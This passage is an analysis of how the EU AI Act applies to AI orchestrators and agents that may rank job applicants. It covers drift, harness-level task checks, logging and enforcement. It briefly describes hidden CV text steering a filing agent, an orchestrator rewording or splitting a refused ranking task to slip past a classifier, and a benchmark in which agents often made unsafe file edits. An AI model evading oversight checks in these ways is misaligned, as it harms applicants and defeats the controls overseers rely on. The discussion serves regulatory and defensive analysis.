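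Smaller changes are less clear. The retailer might use the same tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or change the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page. Changing the weights alters neither the code nor the training data, but it can still change who reaches the shortlist. The vendor could also replace the language model inside the tool, but then the vendor, not the retailer, would have made the modification.

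Whether a customer becomes the provider depends heavily on the range of changes the vendor's original assessment covered. If the vendor tested the tool with a range of scoring weights and documented the results, a customer who stays within that range has made a foreseen change. A narrower assessment costs the vendor less but leaves more customers at risk of becoming providers. Schnurr suggests that the Commission publish criteria and lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, and that it consider periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one.

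An orchestrator that is not high-risk has no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. Schnurr therefore considers the rules on substantial modification hard to apply to general-purpose systems. Under the Act, point (b) does not apply to an orchestrator that is not high-risk, and only a change of purpose under point (c) can make its deployer a provider.

### Behaviour that drifts at runtime

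An agent can also change its behaviour without anyone updating it. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which this happens.

An agent may choose among tools its provider has documented, look up new documents, or adapt to earlier messages in the same session. None of this is a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. For example, a ranking agent is behaving as designed when it reads one CV with a document scanner and another with a translation tool.

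An agent may also keep learning, for example by updating its model based on which candidates the firm hires. Nannini and colleagues treat this as a possible substantial modification. Article 43(4) exempts changes the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation, so the outcome depends on whether the learning stays within the limits the provider set.

The hardest case is emergent drift, where an agent combines its tools in a way nobody expected or builds up a memory across sessions that gradually changes how it works. Suppose the ranking agent's memory records that managers often interview graduates of two universities, and the agent begins to rank those graduates higher. No one has retrained the model or edited a setting, but the agent no longer ranks candidates the way it did when the provider assessed it.

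Nannini and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law. The handbook treats a software update as a substantial modification if it alters the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate, if it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and if somebody then makes the modified product available or puts it into service. These conditions suit an update with a release date, but drift has no such date, and nobody supplies the ranking agent again when its memory grows.

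Drift can meet the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23), which requires a change but doesn't specify that a person must make it. Article 25(1)(b) is narrower because it requires the deployer to "make" the modification. If the ranking agent drifts by itself, it makes sense that its original provider has to reassess it and the firm remains a deployer. The firm would have a weaker case for remaining a deployer if it had switched on a memory feature against the instructions, or had filled that memory with its own staff records.

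A provider must also be able to detect drift. Language models vary from one run to the next, so a different ranking may be due to chance rather than a lasting change. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals and comparing its behaviour with the original assessment. They cite a study by Rath, which found that drift in multi-agent systems is measurable but does not progress steadily. They conclude from the Act's requirements on accuracy, logging and oversight that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot lawfully go on the EU market once those requirements apply.

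A group of agents can drift even when each agent is stable. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds afterwards. A planned update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarms may then perform worse, although nobody has changed the alarm system. The same could happen if the provider of a CV-reading agent changed how the agent records part-time work, and a separate ranking agent began to undervalue that work as a result. This could happen without either provider making a substantial modification to its own product.

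### Cases without a clear provider

The table lists situations in which candidates are ranked but neither the vendor nor the firm is clearly the provider of a high-risk system. It applies only where every vendor involved has consistently excluded hiring.

| What happened | Why the firm may not be the provider |
|---|---|
| A manager asked the orchestrator once to fill a post, and it ranked the applicants | The firm neither chose the ranking nor made hiring a regular purpose |
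| Staff in several departments began to compare candidates with a general assistant | Nobody at the firm decided to use the assistant for hiring |
| The orchestrator combined two companies' agents, which ranked the applicants together | The firm did not build or choose the combination |
| A manager ranked applicants although the firm had forbidden it | The manager acted against the firm's instructions |
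| Hidden text in a CV made a filing agent rank the applicants | An outsider caused the ranking |

In the second case, the firm loses its defence once it knows about the practice and tolerates it. A firm that never checked how its staff used the assistant shouldn't have that defence either, though the Act doesn't specify how closely a firm must monitor its staff to avoid becoming a provider.

The manager who ignores the firm's ban is a difficult case because the Article 50 guidelines cover only employees who act under the company's instructions and control. She might be a deployer herself, since she was using the system for professional work. Treating her personally as the provider of a high-risk system would be absurd, because she could not carry out a conformity assessment. The firm should remain responsible if it gave her the tool and did nothing to enforce the ban.

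If nobody has modified the orchestrator's purpose, the orchestrator has not become high-risk, and the firm has neither the duties of a provider nor those of a deployer of a high-risk system. The manager would have no obligation under those rules to oversee the ranking, even though she is the only person who could.

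## What can be checked while the agents run, and who enforces the rules?

Even if nobody owes the high-risk duties for the ranking, the vendor or the firm can still check what the orchestrator is about to do. The Act requires logs and monitoring for high-risk systems, but it does not require this check. It divides enforcement between national authorities and the Commission's AI Office.

### Checking a task before a subagent receives it

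Bisconti and colleagues divide an agentic system into a language model, a harness and an environment of files, websites and databases. The harness is the software around the model that checks each action the model requests, carries out the valid ones and blocks the rest. A check on tasks belongs in the harness, because a model that has just written "rank the candidates" is a poor check on its own instruction. Nannini and colleagues likewise want limits on an agent's privileges to be placed outside the model.

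The harness could check each instruction against the vendor's declared purpose before passing it to a subagent. A classifier, which might be a second language model or a set of rules, would label the instruction with the Annex III use it most resembles, if any. If the vendor has excluded that use, the harness would refuse the task or send it to a person to decide.

Limits on tools and data could support this check. For example, a subagent that books meeting rooms doesn't need access to the mailbox with the applications. According to Bisconti and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent Codex already has separate modes for reading files, changing them and full access, and the self-hosted assistant OpenClaw can allow or deny individual tools. These settings control whether an agent may write a file, but not whether that file contains a ranking of people.

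A provider could also publish a machine-readable file listing each subagent's intended uses, excluded uses and the kinds of data it may process. If the company that sells the bid-comparison agent listed recruitment as an excluded use, another company's orchestrator could read this and send a table of job candidates to a different agent. The Act requires instructions for use only for high-risk systems, and those instructions are for deployers rather than other agents.

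Finally, the harness could record who set the goal, what instruction the orchestrator wrote, which data and tools the subagent received, and what it produced. The harness that Bisconti and colleagues built for their tests keeps a simple record of this kind, listing which files the agent read or wrote, whether each write succeeded and how many lines changed. In the analyst example, such a record would show that a subagent wrote a list of forty names, but not that the list ranked them for a job.

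### The analyst post with a check switched on

Suppose the vendor has excluded hiring as a use and added a classifier. The manager types "fill the analyst post by Friday", and the harness checks the three instructions the orchestrator writes.

| Instruction | Probable result | How the check could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pull education, work history and skills out of each CV | Allowed | The subagent adds a column of "strengths", which the instruction did not mention |
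| Put the candidates in order of fit for the post | Refused or sent to a person | The orchestrator rewords the task and tries again |
| Draft a letter to each candidate below the shortlist | Allowed only if a person drew up the shortlist | The harness cannot tell who drew it up |

The check fails more seriously if the orchestrator splits the ranking among three subagents that record degrees, years of experience and software skills, and a spreadsheet then adds up the points. Each instruction looks like data extraction, so a classifier that reads them one at a time would allow all three.

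The harness could catch this by tracking the data instead of checking the wording. It would label everything in the mailbox as job applications, keep that label on any table made from them, and block any output that scores the people in the labelled data or puts them in order, including the spreadsheet's total. Bisconti and colleagues mention a related system, Fides, which tracks how information flows through an agent to protect confidentiality and integrity. Tracking would not help if the manager copied the three columns into her own spreadsheet and added them up. Tracking could also block harmless work, such as listing candidates in the order of their interviews.

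Even a fairly accurate classifier could raise too many false alarms. Suppose a large firm's orchestrator assigns 10,000 tasks a day, of which 20 are hiring tasks. A classifier that catches 95% of the hiring tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 119 alerts a day, about 100 of them false. A person who sees about five false alerts for every real one may soon approve every flagged task without reading it.

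Sending a task to a person for approval also has legal consequences. If the screen reads "This step ranks job applicants. Continue?" and the manager clicks yes, the firm can no longer argue that the software alone chose the ranking. One click may still be a misuse, but routinely clicking yes would suggest that the firm has adopted hiring as a purpose of the system. The vendor's position would weaken too, because an exclusion that any user can dismiss looks much like permission. If the system refused the task instead, that would be better evidence that the vendor meant the exclusion in its documents.

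A vendor that checks tasks will find out how many of its customers use the product for hiring. An authority could use records of those checks as evidence of what the vendor really intended, so a vendor may have a reason not to check. The draft guidelines do nothing to counter this incentive.

### Whether agents decline such work

If language models refused to rank job applicants, a separate check would matter less. The benchmark by Bisconti and colleagues gives some indirect evidence on this. They ran nine models through 157 chains of office requests in a closed test environment, where each agent could list, read and write files. Most chains began with harmless edits and later included a request that would leave a file in an unsafe state, such as a training record that wrongly cleared somebody. They judged the resulting file rather than the agent's reply.

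The agents produced the unsafe file in 44.4% of 1,403 scored cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, at 92.9%. On the 20 chains based on the Act's high-risk areas, the models' rates ranged from 10% to 100%, but with so few chains, a single one changes a model's rate by about five percentage points.

Bisconti and colleagues also included control chains, which contained only legitimate requests in sensitive settings. The agents refused 5 of 1,020 control items, or about 0.5%. A sensitive setting alone therefore rarely makes them stop, so blanket refusal does not explain the cases where they avoided unsafe changes.

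The 99.5% acceptance rate is for the control requests, which were safe and appropriate edits that the agents were right to carry out. It does not show how often agents accept hiring tasks, because Bisconti and colleagues do not report how many of the requests concerned recruitment. Their example of an employment scenario is a request to alter a candidate-screening record, which is a different task from ranking applicants. The agents also took their requests from a simulated user, whereas the ranking subagent receives its instruction from an orchestrator and may see little of the context.

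Still, the result does not justify relying on refusals as a vendor. There is no obvious reason for a model to refuse a lawful office task such as ranking applicants, and it may not have been given the vendor's documents that exclude hiring.

In the benchmark, the rate of unsafe changes also depended on the harness. It fell from 23.1% to 3.8% when Bisconti and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 Codex in the Codex harness instead of their own, but the agent also rarely made the legitimate changes the user wanted. A vendor that reported only how many hiring tasks its check had stopped would similarly hide whether the check also blocked legitimate tasks.

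### Logs and monitoring for high-risk systems

Article 12 makes some of this record-keeping compulsory for high-risk systems, which must technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help to identify situations that may create a risk or lead to a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and let the deployer monitor how the system operates.

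Article 12 does not list the events a hiring system must record. For an orchestrator sold for recruitment, a log of the final shortlist would hardly be enough, because it would not show which subagent ranked the candidates or on what instructions. The log would need to include the prompts the orchestrator wrote.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. If the recruitment-software company's ranking agent took part, the vendor, the firm and that company might each hold part of the record. The Act does not require them to use a common reference number, so it could be hard to work out afterwards which extracted table led to which ranking.

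Article 26 also obliges the firm to monitor the system as the instructions describe. If the firm has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. As an employer, it must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. It must also tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about them, which would include the candidates for the analyst post.

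Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems, so the provider of a recruitment orchestrator would have to study what happens when the orchestrator passes work to outside agents. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

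None of these duties applies to an orchestrator outside the high-risk class, which makes it harder to discover that a product belongs in it. The best evidence that a vendor's product ranks applicants would be a log of the instructions its orchestrator writes, but the vendor has to keep such a log only if the product is high-risk.

### Agents whose drift nobody can trace

An agent's behaviour can drift at runtime, which may count as a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act".

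Article 12 best supports this claim, because it requires the logs of a high-risk system to help identify a possible substantial modification. A provider has not met that requirement if its records would not let it notice that a ranking agent's memory had begun to favour graduates of two universities. Human oversight also depends on being able to detect such changes, and Article 15 requires the system to perform consistently throughout its life.

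The claim covers fewer systems than it may seem to, because it applies only to drift that is "untraceable". The provider of the ranking agent could keep a fixed set of 200 CVs and have the agent rank them every month, several times with its original memory and several times with its current one. If the rankings differ more between the two memories than between runs with the same memory, the change in memory has changed the agent's behaviour. The provider has then traced the drift to the memory, even if it cannot explain why a particular candidate fell three places. Article 12 requires traceability that is "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", which does not obviously include an explanation of every change.

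This method works for an agent with one task. A general-purpose orchestrator has no fixed set of tasks to repeat, and a test on CVs would not detect drift in how it scores borrowers. The claim is therefore most convincing for an orchestrator that is high-risk because its vendor advertised it for everything.

The requirements do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, and Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard on logging and human oversight had not reached public consultation in early 2026. Regular tests of this kind might satisfy the final standard, or it might require more.

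### National authorities and the AI Office

Market surveillance authorities in each member state enforce most of the Act. Under the Digital Omnibus, however, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. It is also the sole supervisor of AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

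Many office orchestrators will be built on their vendor's own model. Anthropic's Cowork appears to be, since Anthropic also develops the Claude models. The European Union made exceptions for critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, products covered by Annex I, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions, but not for employment.

The AI Office's exclusive role covers the provider, but covers a deployer only if the deployer is the provider or belongs to the provider's group. In the analyst example, the AI Office could supervise the vendor while a national authority supervised the firm, even though both cases would concern the same ranking. If the vendor had licensed the language model from an unrelated company, national authorities would supervise both the vendor and the firm.

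The AI Office can demand information, inspect business premises, and order a company to give it access to a system and explain how it works. It can also order a company to keep data needed for an investigation. This order can apply even when the system is not high-risk, so it partly makes up for the lack of a logging duty, but it cannot recover records that the vendor never made. Instead of fining a company, the AI Office can accept its promises to comply and make them binding.

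A national authority that suspects such a vendor can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The firm will have hired its analyst by then, so the procedure is better suited to investigating a pattern of use across many customers than a single vacancy.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate this division of responsibility and may delay intervention. They also doubt that governments can easily afford the technical expertise that supervision requires. The Digital Omnibus now requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure.

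### Hiring and bank credit in Germany

Germany has divided supervision further. Legal 500 reports that the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecommunications and energy, is the central authority for the AI Act. The financial supervisor BaFin is responsible for AI systems that banks, insurers and other regulated financial institutions use in connection with regulated financial services.

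The table applies these rules to five cases. It assumes that the vendor is not itself a financial institution.

| Use in Germany | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A firm ranks job applicants with an orchestrator built on the vendor's own model | AI Office | Bundesnetzagentur |
| A firm does the same with an orchestrator built on another company's model | Bundesnetzagentur, if the vendor is German | Bundesnetzagentur |
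| A bank scores loan applicants with an orchestrator built on the vendor's own model | Probably the AI Office | BaFin |
| A bank scores loan applicants with a system it built on a licensed model | BaFin | BaFin |
| An electricity supplier assesses whether a household will pay | AI Office or Bundesnetzagentur, depending on the model | Bundesnetzagentur |

The choice of task at runtime can therefore change which authority is responsible. If a bank's personnel office uses an orchestrator to fill a post, the Bundesnetzagentur is probably responsible, because hiring is not a regulated financial service. If the loan department then uses the same product to process loan applications, BaFin is responsible. A fault in how the orchestrator reads foreign documents could harm both job applicants and borrowers, but each authority might see complaints from only one group.

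Supervision could also move from the AI Office to the Bundesnetzagentur if the firm became the provider. An ordinary employer has not developed the language model, so the AI Office's exclusive role would no longer cover the resulting hiring system. The vendor might still owe the firm documentation under Article 25(2), but the Digital Omnibus does not specify which authority would deal with a vendor that refused to supply it.

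### When an authority disputes the classification

The European Commission's *Article 80* sets out a procedure for classifications that an authority thinks are wrong. It applies where a provider has classified its system as non-high-risk "pursuant to Article 6(3)", the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks and the like. The authority evaluates the system against the conditions for the exemption and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply within a set period, and it informs the Commission and other member states if the system is used outside its own country. A provider that does not comply faces fines, and the authority can restrict the system or remove it from the market.

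This procedure would suit a dispute over the extraction subagent if its provider sold it separately for recruitment and claimed the exemption. It does not fit the vendor that has excluded hiring, because that vendor claims to have no hiring system rather than an exempt one. Article 80's title refers more broadly to systems classified as non-high-risk "in application of Annex III", but the operative paragraph mentions only Article 6(3).

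An authority that rejected the vendor's exclusion would still have its general powers to demand documents, investigate and order corrections. It could argue that the product had been high-risk from the start and that the vendor had ignored its duties. But it could not use Article 80's specific rule on fines for providers that misclassify a system to avoid the requirements.

Authorities can also find one kind of vendor more easily than the other. A provider that claims the exemption has to register its system and, according to the European Commission's *Article 6*, show an authority its assessment on request. A vendor that claims to have no Annex III use registers nothing, so an authority would probably learn of its product only through a complaint, a press report or the authority's own tests.

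The procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Article 80* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It can have little effect on hiring and credit systems until the high-risk requirements apply in December 2027. Legal 500 also reports that the guidelines authorities are supposed to use were still a draft on 20 November 2026.

### Fines and complaints

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* summarises the maximum fines.

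| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two figures. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion that sold a hiring orchestrator without a conformity assessment could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure, so a vendor with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. The Digital Omnibus extended the lower limit to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps, except for fines for prohibited practices.

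It also added fines of up to €15 million or 3% for breaches of Article 25(2) and (4). These could apply to a vendor that withholds documentation from a firm that has become the provider, or to an orchestrator's provider that has no written agreement with a subagent's supplier. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company complies, for example by answering a request for information.

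A rejected candidate can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, and the AI Office can act on such complaints. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk Annex III systems, but the candidate has no such right if the orchestrator is not high-risk. She may not know that software ranked her, since the firm's duty to tell her also depends on the classification.

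### Systems already on the market

Many orchestrators that rank applicants after December 2027 may be exempt from the high-risk duties because they predate them. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Under Article 111(2), the Act covers high-risk systems placed on the market or put into service before that date only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. The bans in Article 5 apply regardless.

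The Digital Omnibus clarifies that the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model lawfully went on the market. A vendor that launched its orchestrator in March 2027 could therefore sell the same design to a new customer in 2029 without a conformity assessment, even if it openly advertised the product for use in hiring.

Legal 500 warns that launching a system early will not keep it outside the Act if its design later changes significantly. Vendors of AI agents may find such changes hard to avoid, because they often replace the language model and add tools. A new language model that ranks candidates differently, for example, could well be a significant change.

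Assigning a new task at runtime probably doesn't change an orchestrator's design. If an orchestrator from 2027 first creates a ranking subagent in 2029, it is working out the steps towards a goal, as its vendor designed it to do. Its design is the same even if the product has become much better known as a hiring tool by then.

The rule could favour vendors that advertised most broadly. Suppose one vendor offered help with "any office task" in early 2027. Under the draft guidelines, its product was probably high-risk from the beginning, so Article 111(2) protects it until the design changes. A more careful vendor excluded hiring, but in 2028 a customer turns that vendor's product into a hiring tool. The customer has arguably put a new high-risk system into service after the deadline, and would have all the provider's duties. The customer could reply that the orchestrator was already on the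 market, but Article 111(2) refers to high-risk systems, and the product was not one at that time.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system is an older one whose design has not changed. A town hall that used an orchestrator from 2027 to fill an analyst post would therefore eventually come under the rules, while a private firm could keep using the same version without having to comply.
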